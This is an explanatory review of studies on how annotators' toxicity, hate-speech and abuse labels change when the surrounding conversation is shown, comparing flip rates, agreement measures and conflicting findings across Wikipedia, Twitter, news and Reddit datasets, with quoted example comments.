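# How annotators judge norm violations in isolated snippets and in full context

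## What are annotators asked to judge, and what can be missing?

Researchers and companies pay or train annotators to label things, such as a comment as toxic or harmless, an act as wrong or permissible, or one AI answer as better than another. Moderation software and AI models learn from these labels. Very often, annotators see only the item they are labeling. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one comment asks, "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" and the reply names the film, "Keep the hell out". Without the question, the reply looks like a hostile order, and a moderator would probably call it toxic.

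Annotators look for norm violations, which are utterances or acts that break a moral, social or platform rule. Most of the research concerns toxicity, hate speech and unsafe answers from AI models. The comment being judged is the target, and the comment it replies to is the parent. Context is any information outside the judged item that bears on its meaning or acceptability, including the parent. An annotator who sees only the item gives an isolated label, and one who also sees some specified context gives an in-context label. The label has flipped if the item's final label differs between the two conditions.

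### How a label is made

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, used a fairly typical procedure to look for personal attacks in the discussions behind Wikipedia articles. They asked crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, with separate boxes for attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party, and attacks that the comment only reported or quoted. The team had tried several wordings and kept the one on which annotators agreed most in a trial of 1,000 comments. Workers had to pass a ten-question test, and the team mixed more test questions in with the real ones. At least ten people then labelled each of 115,737 comments.

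The ten answers about a comment still have to be combined into one label. Under majority vote, a comment that seven of ten people call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten call an attack. Using the share of votes as the label keeps the difference, giving 0.7 for the first and 1.0 for the second. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers both ways, and those trained on shares were better even at predicting the majority's verdict.

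Annotators are supposed to judge a text by the definition in their guideline. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) gave annotators three options. Hate attacks a person or group with the intention to vilify, humiliate or incite hatred; counter-hate challenges or condemns hate in another comment; neutral does neither. These definitions require information beyond the text itself. Perspective's definition requires annotators to predict how a reader will react, and they can't properly apply the definition of counter-hate without knowing what the other comment was. An annotator who lacks that information has to imagine a situation in which somebody might have written the text. This imagined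 situation is the assumed context, and annotators seldom get to record it.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that judging AI answers is also annotation. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which an annotator reads two outputs from a model and picks the better one by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The missing context might be who asked the question and why they wanted the answer.

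### From labels to models

A toxicity classifier learns to predict the annotators' label from whatever input its builders give it. Wulczyn and colleagues gave theirs only the comment text, without the discussion or the author's past behaviour, so that anyone could test the model by typing in a sentence and it would work outside Wikipedia. They could then run it over 63 million comments. But without the context, the model gives "Keep the hell out" the same score whatever came before it.

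Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, applied the same approach on a far larger scale, handling 500 million requests a day at its peak. It processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so in longer comments part of the item itself was missing. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers used its scores to filter training text for language models in 29 of these papers and to evaluate such models in 61. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the datasets and models built with its scores remain.

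For AI answers, the counterpart of the classifier is the reward model. It is trained on reward data, which are judgments of which answers are better, and then scores new answers so that developers can train a language model towards the ones that score well. Language models are also increasingly used as annotators. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) asked two Claude models a four-option toxicity question, with and without the parent comment. Like a human annotator, a model sees the parent comment only if someone decides to include it.

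### What can be missing

The most obvious context that can be missing is an earlier message. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), by Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, the comment "Great argument!" reads as praise until one sees its parent comment, which tells someone "you're inherently stupid". The relevant context can also lie outside the parent comment. *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) reports the comment "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb", posted under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress. Annotators who knew about the video called the comment violent, but those who did not know which room it meant did not flag it.

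Annotators may also not know who is speaking, or to whom. A slur from a member of the group it names may be a joke or a sign of belonging, and Hartmann and colleagues list reclaimed slurs among the language that Perspective wrongly penalises. As for the audience, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, quote a tweet that reads "I'm fucking hanging up now." It was a comic reply to someone who had just joked about making a sweary phone call, but on its own it looks like the end of an ugly one. Friends swear at each other without giving offence, and an annotator who sees only one tweet has no way of knowing that these are friends.

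The speaker's purpose matters in much the same way. Someone may repeat a hateful claim in order to condemn it, and Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective labels such counterspeech as hateful. Someone who writes "Bob said Henri sucks" may be complaining about Bob. Wulczyn and colleagues used that example in their annotation form, which had a separate answer box for reported attacks, but the study didn't use those answers. Xenos and colleagues point out that an actor in a play about a murder may speak lines that would be illegal elsewhere.

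Community rules vary too. An insult that gets an editor blocked under Wikipedia's policy on personal attacks could be welcome on a forum for comic abuse. When annotators judge an act instead of an utterance, the description can leave out the circumstances. "She took her neighbour's car without asking" sounds like theft, or something close to it, if annotators aren't told that she was driving an injured child to hospital.

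Some of these kinds of context are harder to recover than others. A platform usually has the parent comment on file and could show it to annotators with modest effort, but the writer's purpose may not be recorded anywhere. This probably explains why most of the experiments on toxicity test earlier messages, so their results provide little direct evidence about the other kinds of context.

In 2020, Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed the ten public toxicity datasets they knew of and found that in seven, annotators had seen no context, not even the parent comment. These included the two largest English collections, with about 2 million comments from Civil Comments and 223,549 from Wikipedia. Of the other three, one had only 1,528 Fox News comments from ten discussion threads, most of them labeled by a single annotator. Annotators of an Arabic set saw the article's title but no earlier comments.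 Professional moderators had followed whole threads when labeling a Greek set of 1.6 million comments, but the released data omitted the threads. None of these datasets could be used to train a system on target comments properly linked to their parents.

Newer datasets such as *ModelCitizens* (2025) include toxicity labels gathered both with and without conversational context. But *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) describes the use of conversational context as "still not the norm".

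### Agreement and validity

Would the usual quality checks catch the problem? Mostly they would not, because the usual check is whether annotators agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators give the same label, and it flatters them when violations are rare. Suppose that two people each flag five comments out of a hundred as toxic, and never the same five. They agree on 90 comments and on not one toxic comment. Researchers therefore correct for chance, often with Krippendorff's alpha, for which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula

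α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement to expect if annotators handed out the same mix of labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The two annotators above score about −0.05. Real data can show a similar gap: *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four studies with raw agreement above 85% and alpha below 0.45, all with few positive labels. Wulczyn and colleagues got 0.45 for personal attacks, which they describe as in line with other crowdsourced work on toxic behaviour.

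Agreement between annotators doesn't establish validity, the degree to which a label measures what its users take it to measure. Suppose three annotators label four comments without seeing the parent comments. All three mark "Keep the hell out" and "You are an idiot" as toxic, and "Thanks, fixed" and "See the talk page" as fine. Observed disagreement is zero, so alpha is exactly 1. But "Keep the hell out" answered the question about the film, so one of the four unanimous labels is wrong in context. The annotators judged the sentence sensibly, but the dataset's users will read the label as a judgment of what happened in the conversation.

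Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the label, from impossibility, where the data do not. A better guideline resolves ambiguity, but neither it nor retraining helps annotators judge a reply shown without its parent. If annotators imagine different situations, their labels vary and alpha falls, which may prompt someone to investigate, but if they all imagine the same wrong situation, alpha stays high and the dataset looks fine. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) makes the general point that annotators can be perfectly reliable while sharing a misconception.

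Two panels of annotators can each be reliable and still support different conclusions. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one automated judge with two panels that had rated the same items. The panels' average ratings had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. The judge looked strongly validated when compared with one panel, but its scores were uncorrelated with the other panel's ratings. The comparison doesn't show which panel was right, if either was.

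### Two ways to test what context does

To find out whether context changes labels, researchers compare labels collected with and without it, mostly in one of two ways.

One way to test the effect of context is to give the same items to separate groups. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had one group judge 250 Wikipedia comments without context, while another also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. Each comment got three judgments per group. No annotator could belong to both groups, so nobody could remember a parent comment while judging its reply in isolation. If the groups are otherwise alike, a difference in how often they label comments toxic is decent evidence that context matters.

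Single flips are much weaker evidence. If 30% of all potential annotators would call a comment toxic, with or without its parent, two independent panels of three will reach opposite majorities about a third of the time by chance. Chance flips should be equally common in both directions, so a lopsided count is still evidence that context had an effect, but the raw count overstates that effect. The problem gets worse if the groups differ in other ways. Xenos and colleagues compared existing isolated labels, from ten annotators per comment, with new in-context labels from five. Ljubešić and colleagues object that the two sets came from different projects and platforms, and very likely from different people.

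They used the same annotators in both conditions, so differences in how strict individual annotators are would largely cancel out. Ten experienced annotators, all master's students in Ljubljana, labelled 10,759 YouTube comments and replies in full threads, then labelled the same collection two weeks later as shuffled single comments. Because the in-context round came first, any benefit from practice would favour the isolated labels, against the team's hypothesis. Menini and colleagues also began with context, on 8,018 tweets, and collected isolated labels from the same pool of crowdworkers about three months later.

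A weakness of this design is that annotators may remember their earlier judgments. Menini and colleagues relied on the three-month gap to limit this. Ljubešić and colleagues never showed an annotator the same comment twice, but this brings back some of the difficulty with separate groups, because different people judged each comment in context and alone. Their experiment can show that ten annotators as a group label differently when they have the thread, but not that any one of them changed their mind about a comment.

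An annotator may judge the same comment differently on another day, and researchers rarely measure how often this happens. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. So when a label differs between the rounds with and without context, the change may have little to do with context. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) reviewed 1,070 tweets from Menini and colleagues' data whose labels had changed, and judged that the context had been needed in 55% of them. In the rest, they judged that the annotators had misjudged the tweet in one of the rounds, or that it was unclear either way. One author made these judgments, and another reader might sort the tweets differently.

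Annotators may also not read the context they get. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers who received more of the preceding thread tended to ignore it altogether. The researchers cut the context down to the parent comment and the title, and made workers look at the parent by asking whether it was less toxic than the target, more toxic, or about the same.

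## How often do toxicity labels change when the conversation is shown?

When Pavlopoulos and colleagues studied this question in 2020, they noted that nobody had published even basic figures on it. Their experiment and three others, all published by 2022, are still the main evidence. The share of comments whose labels changed ranges from 5% to 38% across the experiments, mostly because the researchers picked different comments and counted different things as a change. Their results also conflict on whether seeing the conversation makes comments look better or worse.

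### Two experiments with opposite results

Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew their 250 comments at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages, using only replies of 10 to 400 characters. The 23 workers who saw only the comments labelled 11 of them toxic. The 19 who also saw the parent comment and the discussion title labelled 16 toxic.

Those totals understate how many labels changed, because nine comments became toxic with context while four stopped being toxic. Together, these 13 changes affected 5.2% of the comments. Annotators found one comment, which began "Pigs Are People Too", toxic only when they could see that it answered a question about a user being a lesbian. Another contained the words "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?", which look vile alone. The writer was asking how people might misread an icon discussed in the parent comment, which had a flame on top of the gay pride emblem.

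The team reports the overall rise as statistically significant, but nine flips to toxic against four the other way is weak evidence that showing the conversation makes toxic labels more likely. If flips both ways were equally likely, at least nine of the 13 would go towards toxic about 13% of the time. Only 20 of the 250 comments got a toxic label from either group, and only seven of those got one from both.

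Pavlopoulos and colleagues then collected a larger set, mainly to train classifiers. Keeping the two groups of workers separate had slowed the work, so they dropped that rule and had workers label 10,000 comments without context and a different 10,000 with it. Workers labelled 59 comments (0.6%) toxic without context and 151 (1.5%) with it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But because no comment was in both sets, it isn't possible to count how many labels changed when context was shown.

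The share of comments labeled toxic in isolation was 4.4% in the small set and 0.6% in the large one, a sevenfold difference, even though both sets were drawn at random from the same source with the same limits on length and reply depth. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trust the larger set more. Different workers may account for the gap, and if they do, the choice of workers affected the labels more than showing the parent comment did.

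Menini and colleagues got the opposite result from tweets. They started with a widely used collection of about 100,000 tweets and went back to Twitter for the threads. They could retrieve only 55% of the harmless tweets and under 40% of the abusive ones, because users had deleted the rest or Twitter had suspended the accounts. Of the tweets they retrieved, 8,018 had at least one earlier tweet in the thread. The remaining abusive tweets may well be milder than abuse on Twitter generally, and some threads were missing earlier tweets.

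Three native English speakers judged each tweet after reading all the earlier tweets that the team could find, and the majority decided the label. With this context, they labelled 800 tweets (10%) abusive. Workers from the same pool later judged the tweets without it and labelled 1,472 (18%) abusive. For example, "Those damn victims...they're the worst!" can look abusive on its own, but it was a sarcastic reply to news that a university trustee was running out of sympathy for a sexual abuser's victims.

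The collection's original annotators also judged these tweets without context, and labelled 1,931 of them hateful or abusive. Menini and colleagues collected new labels both with and without context, and their annotators, following new instructions, labelled 459 fewer tweets abusive in the no-context condition. If Menini and colleagues had compared their in-context labels with the original ones, they would have attributed a drop of 1,131 abusive labels to context, instead of 672.

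The totals show only the net change, so 672 labels, or 8.4% of the tweets, is the minimum number that changed. The true figure is higher because some tweets gained the abusive label while others lost it. The later review by Anuchitanukul and colleagues covered 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed, or 13% of the set. If those were all the changed tweets, 871 lost the abusive label when annotators saw the thread and 199 gained it.

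Menini and colleagues also observed that annotators called fewer tweets abusive when the thread was longer. With context, they labeled 12% of tweets abusive when there was one earlier tweet, 10% when there were two to five, and 6% when there were six or more. The share also fell when annotators saw the tweets in isolation, from 20% to 18% to 14%, even though they couldn't see how long the thread was. Tweets deep in long threads apparently look less abusive to begin with. Context lowered the share by about eight points in each group, but thread length may still have some effect, since context removed 42% of the abusive labels after one earlier tweet and 56% after six or more.

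Swearing explains much of the difference between the conditions. Menini and colleagues checked each tweet against a list of profanities and measured the association between swearing and the abusive label, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means they always coincide. The association was 0.77 for isolated labels and 0.39 for in-context labels. Annotators who didn't see the thread came fairly close to labelling tweets as abusive based on whether they contained swear words, which may partly explain why the labels for tweets and Wikipedia comments moved in opposite directions.

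### When the score changes but the label doesn't

Both of these experiments used majority labels, so context could shift opinion without changing the label. Xenos and colleagues therefore kept the share of annotators who called a comment toxic as its score, and defined

δ = isolated score − in-context score

A positive δ means that a comment looked less toxic to annotators who saw its parent comment. One reply accused someone of "innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of the annotators who saw it alone called it toxic. None of the annotators who saw it in context did, so its δ is 0.7. The parent comment was about people who had ruined their own country's environment and were "coming here to do the same". The reply "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" has a δ of about −0.43, because the share of annotators who called it toxic rose from 36.6% in isolation to 80% when they saw that it followed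 "Oh Don you are soooo predictable."

The team took 10,000 random comments from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news articles, and showed each one with its parent comment to five annotators from English-speaking countries. For the isolated comments, they used the archive's existing toxicity scores. The score was the same in both conditions for 66.1% of the comments, lower with context for 24.3%, and higher with context for 9.6%. When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no labels, context changed only 5.3% of them.

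Many of the small changes in score would probably have happened even without the context. Xenos and colleagues report that ten people rated each comment in isolation, but a score of 36.6% can't come from exactly ten people. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, which used the archive's individual votes in 2026, found that 66% of the comments it covered had only four such raters. Four people can produce scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and five can produce 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Only 0 and 100% appear in both lists, so δ can't be zero unless both panels are unanimous.

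Suppose that each annotator has a 5% chance of calling some mild comment toxic, whether or not the parent is there. The chance that all nine annotators call it harmless is 0.95⁹, or 63%. In nearly all of the other 37% of cases δ will differ from zero, although context has done nothing. That is a larger share than the 33.9% that Xenos and colleagues observed. Chance of this kind doesn't explain why falls outnumbered rises by two and a half to one, at least where the panels were of similar size. (Where ten people had voted on the isolated comment, a stray toxic vote was likelier among the ten than among the five, which tilts the count towards falls.)

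Chance is less likely to explain the change in the final labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* reports that the original annotators called 7.2% of these replies toxic, while those who saw the parent called only 1.2% toxic. At least five in six of the comments labeled toxic therefore lost that label. A flip rate of 5.3% is too low to produce this net fall of six points. Ties probably explain the discrepancy, because the 2026 analysis counts a comment as toxic when half of its annotators say so, and two-to-two votes are common in a panel of four.

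The parent comment may not explain all of this large fall, because the two sets of labels came from different projects. The tweets show that changing the annotators and instructions can remove hundreds of labels even when the context stays the same. The new annotators do seem to have used the parent, since their toxic labels clustered more tightly under toxic comments. A reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be labeled toxic as a reply to a harmless one when annotators saw replies in isolation, and 3.36 times as likely when they saw the context. Some of that increase might also have come from the new annotators being more lenient and flagging only the worst replies.

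Xenos and colleagues describe the fall as consistent with the 2020 Wikipedia experiment, which several of them had also worked on, but that experiment found a rise. Schmid, von Däniken and colleagues (2025), in *HICC*, misreport the one-third figure. They cite it as the share of comments judged toxic in isolation that became neutral when annotators saw the parent comment, but it is the share of all comments whose score changed in either direction.

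### Three labels instead of two

*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* has the highest rate of change of the four. Its researchers wanted examples of people answering hate, which are rare in a random sample, so they searched Reddit with a list of hate words built from 1,726 candidates. When a comment contained one of the words, they paired it with the comment before it and with each of its replies. This gave them 6,846 parent-target pairs from 416 discussions.

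After reading the parent comment, 375 annotators labelled the target comments as hate, counter-hate or neutral. To make them read both in order, the form showed the parent first and revealed the target a few seconds later. Another 299 annotators labelled the targets without seeing the parent. The researchers collected five judgments per item, estimated each annotator's competence, and removed the least competent annotators one by one until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. This removes careless annotators, but it may also remove careful ones who read the comments in an unusual way.

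Some of the changes are easy to understand. "A brick is more effective" is odd but neutral until one reads the parent comment, which says that a woman needs "a high-five in the face with a chair". "You're a sick person" looked like hate on its own, but annotators who saw the parent comment took it as a rebuke to someone who had just told another user to watch incest porn.

Each row of the results table represents a label given with the parent shown, and the columns show how the same comments were labeled without it. Of the comments that annotators labeled hate with the parent, 57.4% had also been labeled hate in isolation, 8.4% counter-hate and 34.2% neutral. The 34.2% therefore changed from neutral to hate when annotators saw the parent, but the paper's text reverses the direction and gives it as hate to neutral.

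The rows also differ in size. With the parent, 28% of all targets were hate, 23% counter-hate and 49% neutral. Multiplying each row by its share gives every cell as a percentage of all comments:

| Label with the parent | Hate in isolation | Counter-hate in isolation | Neutral in isolation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 16 | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Counter-hate | 4 | 6 | 13 | 23 |
| Neutral | 5 | 4 | 40 | 49 |
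| Total | 25 | 12 | 63 | 100 |

The labels on the diagonal, which didn't change, add up to 62%, so 38% of the labels changed. That is a lot, but less than the "most comments" reported in the paper's abstract. A majority changed only for counter-hate, where 74% of the comments that annotators recognised as counter-hate with the parent had a different label without it.

When annotators could see the parent comment, the share of comments labelled hate rose only from 25% to 28%, while the share labelled counter-hate nearly doubled. This makes sense, since a rebuke is hard to recognise without the comment it answers. Of the comments labelled hate in isolation, about 64% were still labelled hate with the parent shown, 19% became neutral, and 17% became counter-hate. Judged by the in-context labels, a platform that removed comments based on the isolated labels would remove about one objection to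 hate for every four hateful comments.

### Later datasets

Researchers have mostly stopped comparing labels made with and without context. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, write that earlier work has "firmly established" the importance of conversational context, and cite three of the four experiments above along with Ljubešić and colleagues' YouTube study. Their own collection covers Reddit threads in six languages and is far larger than the earlier ones. The language model GPT-4o labelled 125,000 of the comments, and native speakers labelled just under 3,000. All of this labelling was done in context, so the collection can't be used to measure how often context changes a label.

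The same goes for Schmid and colleagues' German dataset. Thirteen trained students browsed heated discussions on X, read the surrounding conversation and picked out 1,812 comments, nearly all of them hateful or toxic. One comment, "A green study?", sounds like a neutral question, but an earlier reply had called the Greens "brainless", and the student labelled the question toxic. An annotator without the thread would very likely have let it pass, but the team didn't test this with people. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse from the structure of conversations, still relies on the 250 Wikipedia comments and the 8,018 tweets to show how context affects human labels, and notes that the two sets gave opposite results.

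*ModelCitizens* is the main recent exception. In that study, 828 annotators in the United States rated 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people, for how toxic each would be to the group concerned. Three of the six ratings for each statement came from members of that group. GPT-4o then wrote a harmful and a benign conversation around each statement, adding one comment before it and one after. Annotators rated the 4,302 conversations that passed a quality check.

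The share of toxic labels was 40% both with and without context, but labels tended to move from benign to toxic for statements about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to benign for the other five groups. With context, group members and outsiders also agreed more on statements about Asian and Black people, and less on statements about the other groups.

These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The researchers chose how many of the conversations would be hostile, so the matching totals partly reflect that choice, and real conversations might shift labels more in one direction. Annotators also saw a reply that came after the statement, unlike in the earlier experiments. The finding that opposite shifts can cancel out is still consistent with the Wikipedia comments, where nine labels changed one way and four the other, for a net rise of only five.

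### Why the rates run from 5% to 38%

The table compares the four experiments. "Flagged" means that the final label was toxic, abusive or hate. For Xenos and colleagues, the shares of flagged comments come from the 2026 analysis. The figures for changed tweets use the count of 1,070 from the later review.

| Experiment | Items | Context shown | Flagged, isolated → in context | Changed | Changed, among items flagged in either condition |
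|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments | Parent and discussion title | 4.4% → 6.4% | 5.2% | 65% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets with an earlier tweet | All earlier tweets found | 18% → 10% | At least 13% | At least 64% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random news comments | Parent | 7.2% → 1.2% | 5.3% of labels, 33.9% of scores | At least 83% |
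| *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* | 6,846 Reddit comments found through hate words | Parent | 25% → 28% | 38% with three labels, 21% as hate or not hate | 57% |

The measured rate of change depends heavily on the scale. From the same judgments, Xenos and colleagues got 33.9% when they compared scores and 5.3% when they compared labels.

A labelling scheme with more categories also records more kinds of change. The 38% includes Reddit comments that go from neutral to counter-hate, which would not count as a change if annotators were asked only whether a comment was hateful. Merging neutral and counter-hate into "not hate" lowers the rate to 21%.

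Even among studies that count yes-or-no labels, the share that change still ranges from 5% to 21%, and sampling matters most here. Most comments on the internet are harmless with or without context, so they make up most of a random sample. Xenos and colleagues showed how much selection can affect the result within a single archive. They trained a model to predict δ from a comment's text, used it to choose 250 comments that looked sensitive to context, and drew another 250 at random. They counted a comment as context-sensitive if its two scores differed by more than the combined standard errors of the two panels. By that test, 39.6% of the chosen comments were sensitive to context, compared with 17.2% of the random ones.

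The flip rate can be split into two parts:

share of comments that flip = share flagged in either condition × share of those that flip

The share of all comments whose label changes is the share flagged in either condition multiplied by the share of flagged comments that change. For the Wikipedia comments this is 8% × 65%, or about 5%. For the tweets it is 21% × 64%, or about 13%, if the review covered every changed label. For the Reddit comments, labeled as hate or not hate, it is 37% × 57%, or 21%. These rates differ mainly because the share flagged varies more than fourfold, since the share of flagged comments that change only ranges from 57% to 65%. So a low rate of change among random comments doesn't mean that isolated labels are reliable for the comments flagged as violations. In all four experiments, more than half of the comments whose final label was a violation in either condition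 were not labeled as violations in the other.

Some of those flips are due to chance, because separate panels can disagree about the same comment. If each annotator has a 50% chance of calling a comment toxic, two-thirds of the cases in which at least one of two panels of three flags it will be flips, even if both panels saw the same text. Many flagged comments are less borderline than that, and chance can't explain why abusive labels on the tweets fell by nearly half. But to separate the effect of context from ordinary disagreement, researchers would need a second set of isolated labels, collected under the same instructions as the first, and none of the four teams reports collecting one.

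## Why do studies disagree on whether context makes comments look worse?

When annotators could see the conversation, they labelled more comments as violations on Wikipedia and YouTube, and fewer on Twitter and under news articles. These results can all be right, because the conversation makes some comments look better, such as swearing between friends, and others look worse, such as a reply that is insulting only because of the comment it answers. Whether the total rises or falls depends largely on how many comments of each kind the researchers collected. Chance, the choice of annotators and the exact question they were asked also affect the result.

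### How the papers report one another

A reader who relies on the papers' summaries of each other could easily miss the conflict. Xenos and colleagues mistakenly claim that the fall in scores they found was consistent with the Wikipedia result. *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021), a shorter version of their study, makes the same claim, but it also states plainly that most of the scores that changed went down.

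Ljubešić and colleagues then cited the shorter paper as evidence that context leads to more toxic labels. They may have known that the Wikipedia study found a rise and taken the word "consistent" at face value. They described the direction of the effect as "mostly answered by now" and predicted a rise in their own YouTube data. They found one, as the share of acceptable labels fell from 74.1% to 71.6% with context, so the mistake did not undermine their result. But their paper gives the impression that all three studies agree, when one found the opposite.

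Menini and colleagues noticed that their result contradicted the Wikipedia experiment and pointed out that their own annotators had seen more of the conversation. This difference doesn't explain the conflict, because abusive labels also fell by 42% among tweets with only one earlier tweet to show, and the annotators of the news comments saw only the parent comment.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues repeat the claim that longer threads make tweets look less abusive, although tweets from longer threads were also rated less abusive when annotators saw them in isolation. The annotators labeled the tweets in context first and in isolation three months later, but the paper reverses this order and treats the isolated labels as a first attempt that context later corrected. If the annotators became stricter during those three months, that would account for part of the difference between the two rounds.

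### Swear words and veiled attacks

Annotators who see only the comment have to judge it mostly by its wording. In an example from Menini and colleagues, "hell yeah bitches hate that shit" looks like an insult to women on its own, but it was a joking reply to someone who had promised to stop using the word "bitches", starting "next week sometime".

Swearing seems to explain nearly all of the fall in abusive labels on Twitter. The correlation between swear words and the abusive label was 0.77 in isolation and 0.39 in context. If 18% of the tweets contained a swear word, these correlations imply that annotators labelled about 82% of those tweets abusive in isolation, but only 35% in context. For tweets without swear words, the share was between 4% and 5% in both conditions.

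The 18% is a guess, but the correlation of 0.77 is possible only if the true figure is between about 12% and 28%. Anywhere in that range, context cuts the abusive share of the tweets with swear words by more than half and changes the share of the other tweets by less than three percentage points.

In news comments, mentioning a group may have a similar effect to swearing. One commenter asked whether a petrol station attendant should be able to refuse to serve a gay man. Of the annotators who saw only this comment, 60% called it toxic. None of those who saw it in context did, where it replied to an explanation of why making a cake is different from selling petrol. Another comment began "Is the post implying that the judge is gay?", and context reduced the share of annotators who called it toxic from 83% to 20%. Xenos and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate large changes, so the examples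 don't show how common such changes are.

Other comments are harmlessly worded but look worse in context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of the reply "nope, I don't think so", which sounds like mild disagreement until one reads the question it answered, "might it be that I am sincere?" On YouTube, someone asked how to get a gun in Canada and added "I'm ready to go to war" under a video about a press conference where the prime minister had announced more gun control. Both annotators who saw the discussion called the comment violent, but only one of the two who saw it alone did.

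### How the mix sets the direction

Context can reduce the number of comments labeled toxic on one forum and increase it on another, even if annotators respond to context in the same way on both. In a hypothetical example, two forums have 1,000 comments each, and annotators without context flag all the friendly swearing as toxic and miss all the veiled attacks. When they see the conversation, they stop flagging 60% of the friendly swearing and start flagging half of the veiled attacks. If the first forum has 100 comments with friendly swearing and 20 veiled attacks, 60 comments lose the toxic label and 10 gain it, for a net fall of 50. If the second has only 10 comments with friendly swearing and the same number of veiled attacks, six lose the label and 10 gain it, for a net rise of four.

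The real samples differed in much the same way. On Wikipedia, annotators without context flagged only 11 of the 250 comments. With context, four of those 11 lost the label (36%) and nine of the other 239 gained it (3.8%). On Twitter, 1,472 tweets were flagged without context. If the later review of 1,070 changed tweets covered every change, 871 of the flagged tweets lost the label (59%) and 199 of the other 6,546 gained it (3.0%). Unflagged comments gained the label at a similar rate on both sites, but a far larger share of the Twitter sample was flagged at the start and so could lose it.

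In general, let *f* be the share of comments flagged in isolation, *q* the share of those that lose the label in context, and *r* the share of the unflagged comments that gain it. Then

net change = (1 − f) × r − f × q

which is positive only when *f* is below r / (q + r). With the Wikipedia rates, this threshold is about 9%. Annotators without context had flagged 4.4%, so the total rose. If they had flagged 18%, as on Twitter, the same two rates would have produced a fall of between three and four points. In the larger Wikipedia sample they flagged just 0.6%, so the total had almost no room to fall.

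This is only a rough guide, because the Wikipedia rates come from just four and nine comments, and another sample would have different rates. In the Reddit hate-speech experiment, annotators flagged 25% of comments in isolation, well above the Wikipedia threshold, yet the share labelled hate still rose to 28% with context. About 16% of the comments that had not looked hateful did so once annotators saw the parent comment. The researchers had found these exchanges by searching for hate words, so the sample probably contained an unusual number of replies whose hostility depended on the parent comment.

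### Which conversations produced the changes

Anuchitanukul and colleagues looked more closely at the tweets whose labels had changed. They excluded those they thought too unclear to label, took a random sample of 250 from the rest, and sorted the sample by what came before each tweet. In context, 186 were non-toxic and 64 were toxic.

Among the tweets that lost the toxic label, 69% followed a neutral conversation, compared with 58% of the whole sample. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the tweets that gained the label followed a neutral conversation. Those tweets most often followed a negative conversation (42%).

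Many of the tweets that lost the toxic label used swear words for emphasis. After someone posted news of a missing man found inside a python, one tweet praised mongooses for "fuckin em up", meaning snakes. Another swore at a basketball team. In a third, the writer was "disgusted" to learn that their mother's new boyfriend had been in prison for beating his ex-girlfriend. Annotators who saw that tweet alone labelled it toxic, although the writer was worried about their mother.

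Context made sarcastic comments look more toxic, and sarcasm accounted for about 13% of the toxic examples. Annotators labeled a tweet that began "This is adorable" as toxic only when they saw that it followed a series of taunts from the same user.

A hostile conversation can help annotators recognise a hostile reply, but it might also make an ordinary reply look hostile. A calm or sympathetic conversation could make annotators too lenient. The author who reviewed all 1,070 tweets thought annotators were wrong in 21% of cases in isolation and 10% in context. One of the supposed in-context mistakes involved a tweet that called someone "a disgusting excuse for a human". Annotators flagged it when they saw it alone, but not when it appeared among complaints about a president who "sexually assaults women". The reviewer thought it was toxic either way, though one could reasonably disagree.

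### What annotators imagine when context is missing

When annotators label a comment in isolation, their judgment depends partly on the context they assume. Swear words, for example, look hostile if they picture two strangers arguing but harmless if they picture friends. The toxicity experiments didn't record what annotators imagined, but a study of images gives some idea of how such assumptions affect judgments.

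In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge the safety of AI-generated images, using 1,000 pairs of images and the prompts that produced them. The prompts came from a collection written to provoke harmful images. Each annotator saw about 50 pairs and could explain their ratings in a comment box. Two-thirds of the annotators left comments, 5,372 in total.

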